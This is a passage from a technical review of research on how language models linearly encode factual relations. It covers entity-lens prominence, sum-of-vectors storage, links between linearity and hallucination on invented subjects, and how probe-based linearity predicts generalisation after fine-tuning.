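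Another caveat is that Rohweder and colleagues tuned each LRE on the same subjects they then scored. They did fix the lens at layer 17 in advance for every relation, but they didn't test how sensitive the result is to this choice. Layer 17 was also the best layer for the LRE in 15 of the 28 relations.

With only 28 relations, a couple of errors can change the overall correlation substantially. It would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74 if Rohweder and colleagues had not corrected the spurious perfect scores for the two relations involving years.

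### The number of possible answers

A linear map can more easily produce the right answer when the options are two genders than when they are hundreds of names. Rohweder and colleagues tested for this effect using the average number of subjects that share each answer. This average had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with faithfulness and was almost unrelated to the lens score (0.09). Because the average and the lens score carry different information, controlling for shared answers strengthened the lens score's correlation with faithfulness instead of weakening it.

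The effect is clearest in the relations that the lens predicts badly. Three were more faithful than their lens scores suggested: the gender of a first name (by 29 percentage points), a person's university (by 26) and the continent of a landmark (by 24). Few people are known for their university, but the answer very often starts with "University". Nearly three-quarters of the landmark answers are Antarctica, so faithfulness can be high even when a landmark's continent isn't prominent.

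These three scores are probably inflated. Even after its unexpected boost, gender had a faithfulness of only 0.53. If the names are split evenly, a map that always gave the same gender would score about 0.50.

The largest errors in the other direction were for a person's father (38 points below the prediction), a person's mother (30) and a company's chief executive (26). Each of these relations has hundreds of possible answers, and nearly every subject has a different one.

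One-to-one relations can be linear, as the table shows. The ranks are converted from the published lens scores.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Median rank of answer in the lens | Faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Band a singer leads | 1.0 | 31 | 0.86 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 32,000 | 0.05 |
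| Person's sport | 64 | 17 | 0.95 |
| Landmark's continent | 189 | 270 | 0.92 |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 0.59 |

A country has only one capital, just as a person has only one father, but the dataset has 24 capitals and more than 900 people paired with their fathers. Countries are much better known than most of those people. The low scores for fathers could therefore come from the larger answer set, the more obscure subjects, or both. The dataset has no large one-to-one relation about famous subjects that could separate these causes.

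### Storing facts as sums of vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues instead asked how a small network could store many facts efficiently. They proved that a network can keep the facts in the subject vectors and use a small MLP only to select the one relevant to the prompt. In one common account, by contrast, the MLPs work like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each combination of subject and relation.

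In their construction, every attribute has a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. The vector for a subject consists of its attribute vectors, placed one after another in separate blocks. Suppose that trumpet is (1, −1, 1) and Alton, where Miles Davis was born, is (−1, −1, 1). With one block for the instrument and another for the birthplace, the vector for Davis is

(1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1)

This is a sum of attribute vectors in which each vector has its own coordinates. The prompt supplies the number of the relation, j, which is 1 for the instrument and 2 for the birthplace. For block number ℓ, the MLP computes a penalty

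p = 2 |ℓ − j|

and replaces each entry v in the block with

max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

The penalty is zero for the block the prompt asks for, so the formula returns v unchanged. For any other block the penalty is at least 2, and since v is only 1 or −1, both terms are zero and the block disappears. If the prompt asks for the instrument, only (1, −1, 1) is left, and the network answers "trumpet".

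This explains how a non-linear network can contain linear relations. The only non-linear step is choosing the block, which depends on the relation. Once the relation is fixed, the same linear operation reads out the block for every subject. An LRE for the instrument would be a matrix that keeps only the first three coordinates.

The storage is efficient because the vectors don't have to get much longer as the number of subjects grows. For N subjects and R relations, the construction needs

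6 R log₂ N + 1

coordinates. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96.

The proof shows that such a network exists, but training might not find it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained small one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the subject vectors were learned, 128 coordinates were enough to memorise all the facts for up to 16 relations. Linear maps fitted on some subjects could then read each relation almost perfectly from the vectors of other subjects.

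As a control, they trained the same models on the same facts, but with subject vectors fixed at random values. These models could also memorise everything, but they needed at least 512 coordinates for 16 relations, and linear maps did no better than chance on the subject vectors. Exposure to facts and perfect recall of them therefore don't guarantee linearity, at least in this artificial setting.

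In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the MLP only selects. They replaced all the facts with new random ones, calculated the new subject vectors according to the sum-of-vectors account, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. An MLP that had stored the old facts as a lookup table could not have done this.

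When the vectors were too short, the errors also matched the theory. With 48 coordinates and 16 relations, the model answered 59% of questions correctly, and in 84% of its errors it gave another attribute of the same subject, such as a birthplace instead of an instrument. Less than 1% of random errors would be of this type. In models with fixed vectors and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this type.

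The theory treats all relations alike, so it can't explain why only some are linear. It predicts that a linear map can decode every relation, including that between a company and its chief executive. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out differences in frequency and the meaning of relations. A model with limited space might give frequent attributes larger or cleaner components, in which case how it stores an attribute would depend on how often it saw that attribute in training. Their experiments can't show this because they use random facts that are all equally frequent.

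### Finding linear output vectors in real models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five pretrained language models, using the trained affine maps described earlier. These maps predict the answer's decoding vector, whereas an LRE approximates the final hidden state. Ravfogel and colleagues call this a more demanding test, and the maps succeeded in a setting where Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding.

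They give two reasons for the difference. They had far more data than the handful of examples the Jacobian method uses. They also trained the maps on cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of a vector. When they minimised the squared distance instead, the maps tended to produce vectors that were far too short.

Squared error can explain the short vectors. When a map can't distinguish which of several answers is right, it can reduce its squared error by predicting a point between them, which is close to zero if the answers point in different directions. Shrinking the output doesn't improve the cosine, so the map has to favor a direction. A study can therefore fail to find a linear map because of how it fits the map, as the comparison of probes and Jacobians for tense also suggested.

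The results fit the idea that the early layers enrich the subject representation. For relations about people, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the model. On T-REx, the best layer was about three-quarters of the way through.

But the test doesn't include the hardest relations. Ravfogel and colleagues had the AI model Claude compile most of the facts, telling it to start with well-known entities and skip any it was unsure about. The final list covers 4,610 entities and 42 relations. It includes a person's birthplace, occupation and religion but not their father or mother, and a company's main founder but not its chief executive. This selection favours the subjects and relations for which the exposure and prominence explanations both predict linearity.

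Even within this group, the differences are large. On T-REx, linear maps predicted the languages a person speaks about 85% of the time, but the place of birth only 30–40% of the time. The models could recall all these facts, so recall alone can't explain the gap. There are many more birthplaces than languages, and a person's language may be easier to infer from their name.

### Do the explanations compete?

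The explanations based on exposure, vector sums and prominence are mostly compatible, because they describe different stages of the same process. A model that reads "France" and "Paris" together thousands of times might learn to make Paris a large component of the vector for France. That component would then be prominent in the entity lens and easy for a linear map to read. In this account, exposure is the cause, a sum of vectors is the format, and prominence is how strongly the vector represents a particular attribute.

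The explanations disagree about what would happen if exposure and prominence varied independently. If exposure works only by making an attribute prominent, co-occurrence should not help predict linearity once we know the lens score. Rohweder and colleagues report the correlations for frequency and the lens separately, so their results don't settle this. The lens correlated more strongly with the same faithfulness scores, at 0.74 compared with 0.46 for co-occurrence, as we'd expect if prominence were the more immediate cause. But we'd also expect this if the lens simply resembled the LRE more closely than a word count does.

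Prominence can't be the whole explanation either. The neutral prompt asks what a subject is known for, but a representation can contain attributes nobody is known for, such as gender. The lens is also much better at distinguishing between relations than between facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens. If they are right, cleaner data should raise the correlation, but until someone shows this, the weak correlation within relations counts against prominence as an explanation.

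Frequency is hard to interpret because it affects so much else. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that an OLMo model recalled it correctly. A relation could therefore be linear because the model knows it well, or known well because it is linear, or frequency could cause both. Recall and linearity can still differ. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%. Stars and constellations co-occurred just 21 times on average.

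All the evidence from real models so far comes from comparing two or three dozen relations that differ in many ways at once. Countries, for example, have short, familiar names and appear often in text. The datasets contain few countries, and the answers to questions about them are well known. Company executives differ from countries in all these respects. Controlling for one variable at a time can help, but with so few relations it can't separate causes that nearly always occur together.

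### What an experiment on training data would have to show

The direct way to test the effect of exposure is to change what a model reads. A model could be trained on text about invented companies, each with a founder and a chief executive. In one training run, it reads each company's name with its founder 5,000 times and with its chief executive 50 times. In a second run, the numbers are reversed. Everything else stays the same, including how often each company and person appears, how many possible names there are, and how varied the sentences are.

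If exposure causes linearity, founders should have a good linear map in the first run and chief executives in the second. If the same relation is more linear in both runs, something about the relation itself must matter. The researchers would also have to compare the relations when the model recalls both equally well, because otherwise better recall could explain the difference. To test prominence, they could keep the number of times each company appears with its founder fixed and add many mentions of a more striking fact about the company. If prominence explains linearity, the founder should become less prominent and the linear map should get worse.

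Parts of this experiment are clearly feasible. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted fictional facts into the pretraining of a model with about a billion parameters, adjusting the number of insertions as training went on, and the model learned them. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents in which a subject and object co-occur helps a model learn the fact, and that removing them hinders it. However, some facts remain unlearned after the additions, and others are still learned after the removals. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, also found models learning some facts mentioned ten times or fewer and forgetting some mentioned more than a thousand times. These experiments concern only whether a model learns a fact. They leave open whether the extra documents also make the relation linear, which the exposure explanation requires too.

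In *Physics of Language Models*, the closest study to the missing experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with its six sentences always in the same order. In other versions, they shuffled the sentences, replaced pronouns with the person's full name, or wrote several differently worded biographies of the same person.

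Models memorised the basic biographies, but the attributes weren't readable from the person's name alone. The information was spread over the other words of the biography. When the training text was more varied, a nearly linear probe could read the attributes from the representation of the name. Because Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training text themselves, this is evidence that the added variety caused the difference.

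A likely reason is that a fixed order lets the model predict each attribute from the whole preceding passage. If the university always precedes the field of study, the model can predict the field without attaching it to the name. When the order varies, the name is the most reliable clue. Ordinary text about famous subjects also varies in order, so this variety may explain part of the effect that Merullo and colleagues attribute to frequency. Shuffling the sentences of a biography doesn't change how often a name and an attribute appear together, so counting co-occurrences can't separate the effect of variety from that of frequency.

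Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when they wrote varied biographies for only some of the people, the model became better at answering questions about the others. An experiment that gave some companies more exposure and used the rest as a comparison could therefore underestimate the effect, because both groups would improve. It would be safer to vary exposure for a whole relation at a time and compare separate training runs.

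## Does linearity show how reliably a model knows its facts?

Models usually recall more facts from relations they represent more linearly. Merullo and colleagues gave OLMo-7B five examples of a relation followed by a new subject, and compared the relation's causality with how often the model named the right object. At the end of training, the two figures were within 11 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.74 across relations. High causality is a reasonable sign that the model recalls most of a relation's facts.

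The five examples may account for some of this agreement. They show the model what kind of answer to give, and Merullo and colleagues cite research suggesting that models use such examples to find a function from inputs to outputs. A relation with a good linear map might benefit more from the examples. Frequency, which is linked to both recall and causality, could also produce the correlation.

### When recall and linearity come apart

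Accuracy was far above causality for only two of the 24 relations, the constellation of a star and the maker of a product. The model gives the right constellation for 84% of stars, so the 44% causality means only that an edit based on one shared map often fails to change the answer. The model may store each star separately, or the information may move out of the subject's position before the edit. The model could also derive some answers from the names, such as by expanding "Cnc" in "rho01 Cnc" to Cancer. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these two relations.

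Whether the constellation relation shows a mismatch between linearity and recall depends on how linearity is measured. Lu and colleagues report a cosine improvement of 0.92 for this relation. By that measure it is highly linear, and good recall would not be surprising.

The opposite mismatch appeared at one training checkpoint, where the relation between a dish and its country had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%. This can happen if the model has learned to read a country out of a dish's representation before it has learned where many dishes come from. If it wrongly places a dish in Spain, an edit that changes the answer to Japan still counts as a success. The gap closed as training went on, which fits this explanation. In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues call accuracy and linearity "somewhat independent".

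Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has stored a fact, because a model can guess from names, as GPT-J did for invented people called Eastwood. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. They built separate datasets for exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, and found that exact recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers, while heuristics and guesses depended more on late MLPs at the end of the prompt.

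If a model can infer a relation's answers from names, its accuracy may be high and a linear map may fit well. But the model would also produce an answer for an invented author with a Swedish-sounding name.

### Questions about people and places that don't exist

A reliable model should decline to answer when it doesn't know. Lu and colleagues tested whether linearity predicts this, using SyntHal, a dataset of 15 factual relations with 200 questions each. Every question is about an invented person, company, landmark, product, star or superhero, so any definite answer is a hallucination. The right response is a refusal, such as "I do not have any information about Emily Brown's father".

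They assembled the names from lists of parts and then searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for accidental matches. Of the 3,000 questions, 2,995 had no matches. The other five were all about superheroes whose names already existed, including Captain Lake.

The researchers put the questions to four instruction-tuned models: Gemma-7B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests and, often, to admit ignorance. The researchers used the system prompt to request a single short phrase as the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response as a refusal or a hallucination. A hedged guess, such as "I am not sure, but his name might be John", counted as a hallucination. The researchers also labelled a random sample of 200 responses by hand, and every label matched Gemini's.

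Lu and colleagues measured each relation's cosine improvement on real facts and compared it with the share of SyntHal questions on which the model hallucinated. Every model hallucinated more often on relations with better linear maps. The researchers repeated the test on two larger models and on the version of Llama without instruction tuning.

| Model | Hallucination rate on SyntHal | Correlation with cosine improvement |
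|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 63.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.0% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no instruction tuning | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters) | 64.1% | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) | 67.9% | 0.58 |

The pattern also appears in larger models. Mistral Large hallucinated more often than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. But all these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table gives little evidence about the much stronger models now in use.

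### How robust is the correlation?

Each correlation is based on 15 relations, so the uncertainty is large. Gemma's 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The result doesn't depend on any single relation, though, because the correlation stayed above 0.5 in all four main models whichever relation the researchers left out. Gemma's rose to 0.80 when they left out the one about superheroes' archenemies.

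The correlation between linearity and hallucination also held when Lu and colleagues measured linearity by faithfulness, using regression maps, instead of by cosine improvement. With this measure, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.83. Differences in question length and in how much the invented names resemble real ones don't seem to explain the result. After controlling for these differences one at a time, the partial correlation across the four models was still between 0.67 and 0.70.

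The prompt mattered much more. Without the instruction to answer in a short phrase, hallucination rates fell to 38% for Gemma and 27% for both Mistral and Qwen, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.80. Llama hallucinated on about 0.1% of questions, too few for a meaningful correlation. A third prompt told the models to answer only if they knew the answer and otherwise to say "I don't know". Gemma and Qwen then stopped hallucinating, and Mistral's rate fell to 4%.

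Linearity predicts which relations lead to hallucinations when a model is inclined to answer, but one sentence in the prompt can prevent nearly all of them. That sentence may also cause unnecessary refusals. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models on questions about invented terms and entities. The models best at declining these questions also tended to decline more questions about things that exist.

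### A map that always returns an answer

Lu and colleagues propose that the linear map itself causes the hallucinations. Two of their invented subjects, a landmark called Tedoso Hall and a company called Dalete Systems, show how this might work.

Asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, the model first builds a representation of the name. It has no facts about the place, but the words may suggest a building with an English name. If the model has something like a shared map for the country of a landmark, it can compute

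W s + b

for this representation as easily as for that of the Eiffel Tower. Nothing in the formula checks whether s belongs to a real landmark. The result is close to the vector for some country, and the model answers "the United States".

A shared map helps much less with the chief executive of Dalete Systems, because the relation between companies and their chief executives is far less linear. On this hypothesis, the model has to retrieve a stored fact about the company. When it finds none, no particular name is strongly favored, and the model can refuse more easily.

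A poor linear map doesn't prevent hallucination. In the example that Lu and colleagues print, the model invented a chief executive for Dalete Systems as well. The hypothesis concerns only how often hallucination happens.

### The same relations have better answers for real subjects

Lu and colleagues asked the four main models about real subjects, using facts from 28 relations, and considered only their definite answers. In all four models, a larger share of these answers was correct when the relation was more linear.

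They left out refusals because they couldn't tell whether a refusal was justified without knowing what was in the training text. This accuracy isn't the same as recall, since a model that answers 10 questions correctly and refuses 90 would score 100%.

Guessing may also contribute, because a model that guesses will often be right when a relation has few possible answers. The dataset lists only one answer per question, so a model that correctly names a company's newer chief executive could be marked wrong. Both problems would favour linear relations.

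The models' wrong answers were more often the right type of thing when the relation was more linear. Across 15 factual relations, the four models gave 13,960 answers that didn't match the dataset. Gemini, this time with access to web search, judged whether each one was the right type, such as a university for a question about someone's university. One answer that failed was "Vice President of Brand Experience and Strategic Partnerships at Condé Nast", given as a position in a sport. About 81% passed. The share that passed for each relation correlated with its cosine improvement at between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the model.

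These results fit the idea of a shared map. If the map is accurate, its output for a real subject is often the right answer, and wrong outputs are usually still the right type of answer. For an invented subject, the same process produces a believable falsehood. *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) reports a related pattern between prompts, in which a linear map can approximate how a model's scores for the country someone lives in depend on its scores for the city. When such a link is strong, learning about one helps the model with the other if the map pairs the right cities and countries, but the model hallucinates if the pairing is imprecise.

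### A few dominant answers could explain the same results

The models would behave similarly even without a shared map, because some relations have a few very common answers. A model that has no information about a building can output "the United States" as its country, and one that has no information about a musician can output "guitar" as the instrument, but there is no similarly common answer for a person's father.

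Common answers can also make a relation look more linear, as Antarctica does for the relation between landmarks and their continents. A small or lopsided set of answers could therefore raise both linearity and the hallucination rate without either causing the other.

Lu and colleagues tested this with several measures of how varied a relation's true answers are. The most informative was the effective number of answers, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the answers. This number is 100 if 100 answers are equally common, but close to 1 if one of them accounts for nearly all subjects.

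They then predicted the 60 hallucination rates (15 relations in four models) from the model's identity and one measure of answer variety, with and without linearity. When the measure was the share of the most common answer, adding linearity raised the explained variation from 52% to 65%. When it was the logarithm of the effective number of answers, the increase was only from 61% to 65% and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). The 60 rates come from the same 15 relations measured in four models, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent measurements would.

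The number and balance of the possible answers can therefore predict much of what linearity predicts about hallucination. Linearity may add some predictive power, but 15 relations are too few to tell.

Jung and Gonen's results complicate the rival explanation. The models they tested made up answers more often when asked what an invented term was used for, or how it got its name, than when asked for a date or a place. Jung and Gonen suggest that looser questions allow more plausible answers. If a small set of common answers were the main cause of hallucination, we might expect the models to make up answers more often when asked about places. However, the test isn't a direct comparison, because an open-ended explanation is easier to improvise than the name of a particular person, and because Jung and Gonen didn't measure linearity.

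### Recognising an unfamiliar name

Whether a model refuses also depends on how familiar the subject seems. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many directions, only a few of them active at a time. Some directions were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't. The same directions separated known from unknown names for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

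These directions affect whether the model answers. Strengthening an "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma 2 model made it refuse nearly every question, even responding that it didn't know about a famous basketball player. When the "known" direction was strengthened, the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" directions also weakened the attention that normally carries attributes from the subject to the end of the prompt.

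A model can represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer questions about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined 2,520 answers about athletes, some of them invented, from the Polish model Bielik and related models. A linear probe could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) changed the strength of one familiarity direction in the newer Gemma-4-12B. This could reduce refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to zero, or raise refusals about well-known ones from 24% to 100%.

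A model's familiarity with a subject can't by itself explain why hallucination rates differ between relations. Seven of the SyntHal relations are about invented people with the same kind of name, so something about the question must make the model more likely to give such a person a profession than a father. The reason could be a shared linear map, but it could also be that some questions have an easy default answer.

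Lu and colleagues call their result suggestive rather than direct evidence for their mechanism. A stronger test would check individual answers. If the map causes the hallucination, it should predict which country the model assigns to each invented landmark better than always guessing the most common country. Editing the landmark's representation with the inverted map should also change the invented country. Weakening the part of the representation that the map uses should make refusals more common.

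### Why the score can't tell us whether to trust one answer

A linearity score is measured for a whole relation, so it is the same for every subject. In a given model, "plays the sport of" has the same cosine improvement whether the question is about LeBron James or an athlete who doesn't exist, so the score can't measure the model's confidence about a particular athlete.

Even as an average, linearity can point either way, depending on what people ask. Take two relations with these invented rates:

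| Subject | Linear relation | Non-linear relation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | 90% right, 10% wrong | 50% right, 10% wrong, 40% refused |
| Unknown to the model | 90% wrong, 10% refused | 20% wrong, 80% refused |

If one question in ten is about an unknown subject, 82% of the definite answers are right for the linear relation and 80% for the non-linear one. If half are, the figures are 47% and 63%, so the non-linear relation now has the more trustworthy answers, even though the scores haven't changed.

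Relation scores also hide large differences between known subjects. Lu and colleagues found that the map for company headquarters improved the cosine far more for some companies than for others. The improvement was similarly uneven across products, and separate maps for cars and software fitted slightly better than one map for all products.

Checking whether the linear map reproduces the answer for a subject doesn't show how reliably the model knows that fact. In the test of capitals by Rohweder and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B named all 22 correctly, including the ten that the map missed. The map can also agree with the model on a false answer.

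Signals computed separately for each fact are better suited to showing how reliably a model knows it. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compared several of them on relational facts. The models' own probabilities were consistently overconfident, and the best-calibrated signal was whether a model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. Checking this requires several prompts per fact, and it might still fail for Tedoso Hall, since a model that places every unfamiliar building in the United States would give that answer for every wording.

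## Does linearity predict what a model can learn from facts it already has?

The evidence on recall and hallucination comes from models whose weights stay fixed. In October 2026, Mehri and Schütze published the most direct test so far of whether linearity also predicts what happens when fine-tuning changes those weights. They taught models invented facts that were linked by a hidden rule to facts the models already had, then tested whether the models could extend the invented facts to new subjects. The models were much better at this for relations whose answers a linear probe could decode before fine-tuning.

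### From Paris to Munich

Mehri and Schütze take the relation between a place and its continent and replace each continent with a randomly chosen animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra". The new relation links Paris to "crab" and Tokyo to "zebra". They fine-tune a model on some of the places, without mentioning continents or the replacement rule, and then ask about the others, such as Munich. Nothing in the original training text links Munich to crabs. If the model answers "crab", it has probably used something that its representations of Paris and Munich share.

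The prompts describe a novel in which every place has an emblem showing one animal, so the model isn't learning anything false about the real Paris. Each training subject appears in four different wordings, and the test uses a fifth. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights and goes through the data 20 times, so the model trains on each new fact 80 times. Every model learned its training subjects perfectly for every relation, so a failure to learn Paris can't explain a wrong answer about Munich.

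The generalisation score is the model's accuracy on the left-out subjects when it chooses among the relation's labels. Mehri and Schütze calculate accuracy for each label and then average the results, so a continent with many places counts no more than one with few.

### Active and inert facts

Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but doesn't generalise from it in a given task. For example, a model might place both Paris and Munich in Europe but fail to connect them when it learns about the crab. The two facts would be inert for this task, but might be active for another. The experiment scores whole relations on a continuous scale, so it has no cutoff between active and inert.

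Mehri and Schütze distinguish this kind of learning from entailment, in which a new fact follows necessarily from known ones. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt studied an example of entailment in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*. A model fine-tuned on the statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo can answer that people in his city speak Japanese. Mehri and Schütze are interested in inferences that are only probably true, such as guessing that someone who grew up in France and writes in French is a native speaker. But in their experiment, every European place gets the crab, so it tests whether a model can discover an unstated rule, not how it handles a rule that sometimes fails.

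### Measuring Pre-linearity

Pre-linearity is the accuracy, minus a baseline, with which a linear probe predicts a relation's answers from the model's subject representations before fine-tuning. For the continent relation, the researchers give the original model the prompt "Paris is located in" and take the hidden state at "Paris", which the later words can't affect.

A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, but some relations have as few as 25 training subjects. A classifier with that many inputs could easily fit accidents of the sample. The researchers therefore reduce each state h to 16 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most:

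zₖ = vₖ · (h − μ) / σₖ, for k = 1 to 16

Here μ is the average state, vₖ is the kth direction, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the states along it. Dividing by σₖ, called whitening, gives all 16 numbers the same spread. The probe then assigns a probability to each answer:

probabilities = softmax(W z + b)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training chooses W and b to minimise the sum of two terms: the cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives the correct answer a low probability, and a penalty of 0.005 |W|² on large weights. The researchers fixed the number of components and the penalty coefficient in advance and used the same values for every model and relation.

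They still had to choose a layer, and choosing the one with the best test score would inflate Pre-linearity. They avoided this with nested cross-validation. Suppose 100 places are available for fine-tuning, with others, including Munich, set aside for the final test. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the 100 places into ten groups of ten, and put one group aside.
2. Split the other 90 into five groups of 18. For each layer, fit the probe on four of these groups and predict the fifth, until every group has had a turn.
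3. Choose the layer with the most accurate predictions and refit the probe there on all 90 places.
4. Predict the ten places put aside in step 1.
5. Repeat with each of the other groups of ten.

Each of the 100 places now has a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on it. Every fit also recalculates μ, vₖ and σₖ from its own training places. Munich and the other left-out places can't influence the choice of layer, the principal components or the probe's weights.

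The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is about 20% for a relation with five equally common answers. If the probe is 70% accurate on that relation, Pre-linearity is 0.50. The highest possible score rises with the number of answers, from about 0.80 with five to about 0.95 with 20.

Pre-linearity and LRE faithfulness aren't interchangeable. The Pre-linearity probe chooses among a relation's known answers instead of the whole vocabulary, and it is trained on the true answers instead of the model's own. A relation can therefore have high Pre-linearity even if the model often gets its facts wrong.

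### Eleven models and 70 relations

Mehri and Schütze tested 11 open-weight models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, including OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 70 relations, 11 come from the 47-relation dataset and 53 from BEAR, the benchmark of relational knowledge. The researchers built the other six from a pool of 300 towns, matching each town to properties such as its region, its elevation or the official language of its country.

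In every model, relations with higher Pre-linearity generalised better. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the 11 models, each calculated across the 70 relations.

| Predictor of generalisation | Controlling for | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | nothing | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Pre-linearity | recall | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Pre-linearity | number of answers | 0.77 | 0.88 |
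| Pre-linearity | number of fine-tuning subjects | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Pre-linearity | subject frequency | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pre-linearity | all four together | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Recall | nothing | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Recall | Pre-linearity | 0.40 | 0.58 |

With all four controls, the lower end of the 95% interval was at least 0.56 in every model. Instruction tuning made little difference. The correlation without controls was 0.87 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 for the instruction-tuned version.

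Recall here is easier than in most of the earlier studies, because the model only has to score "Europe" above the other continents. It predicts generalisation fairly well on its own, but much of this comes from its overlap with Pre-linearity. The formula for a partial correlation shows how this works. Write P for Pre-linearity, G for generalisation and R for recall:

r(P, G given R) = [r(P, G) − r(P, R) × r(R, G)] / √[(1 − r(P, R)²) × (1 − r(R, G)²)]

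Typical values from the study are 0.90 for r(P, G) and 0.69 for r(R, G). If we assume that r(P, R) is 0.60, the two partial correlations are

Pre-linearity, given recall: (0.90 − 0.60 × 0.69) / √(0.64 × 0.52) = 0.84

Recall, given Pre-linearity: (0.69 − 0.60 × 0.90) / √(0.64 × 0.19) = 0.43

Both results fall within the reported ranges. Controlling for recall reduces Pre-linearity's correlation only slightly, whereas controlling for Pre-linearity removes a large part of recall's. Recall still seems to provide some information that Pre-linearity does not, though the evidence is weaker when the researchers compare only the relations' ranks. In that comparison, recall's remaining correlation was between 0.25 and 0.42, and it was clearly above zero in eight of the 11 models.

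Two of the controls may be too weak. The researchers measured recall with a single prompt per relation, which is a noisy measure, so controlling for it removes only part of recall's effect. Their frequency control counts how often the subject appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text, but not how often the subject and object appear together. The latter predicted linearity in OLMo better than subject frequency did, and it could still explain some of the link between Pre-linearity and generalisation.

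### Other labels and other random choices

Because animals might happen to suit some relations better than others, Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on all 70 relations in their smallest model, MiniCPM5-2B-Base, with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, events and substances. The correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, and the relations ranked in almost the same order each time.

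They also repeated the whole set three times in this model with new random pairings of answers and animals and a new random training seed. The correlations were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. They did the same in ten models for the 17 relations from the 47-relation dataset and the pool of towns. Those correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, as one would expect with so few relations.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on lucky labels, but the 70 relations still aren't independent. The six town relations share the same pool of subjects, so a model that represents those towns well may do better on several of these relations at once.

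### What the wrong answers have in common

The correlations compare whole relations, but Mehri and Schütze also looked at individual mistakes. They fine-tuned 11 models on each of 70 relations, and 757 of the 770 resulting models made at least one error on the left-out subjects, for a total of 37,571 errors. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, they could undo the replacement to get "Asia", then check whether the probe had also ranked Asia highly for Munich.

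The researchers compared several explanations for each error, including that the wrong answer was among the probe's top three, or among the original model's top three when asked for the continent. When several explanations fitted, they split the credit equally among them. Some matches will be coincidences, so they also shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, which keeps any general preference for "zebra" but breaks the link with particular places.

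The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe therefore exceeded chance by 12.7 percentage points, about three times the original model's 4.2. This suggests that fine-tuning uses some of the same structure that the probe reads, even when that structure leads to the wrong answer. But the probe leaves nearly four-fifths of the errors unexplained.

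### Is the probe just a smaller version of the task?

The probe learns from the same subjects as the fine-tuned model, and both must sort new subjects into the same groups. In that sense, Pre-linearity is the result of a small trial run of the fine-tuning task. This overlap makes a strong correlation between the two measures less surprising.

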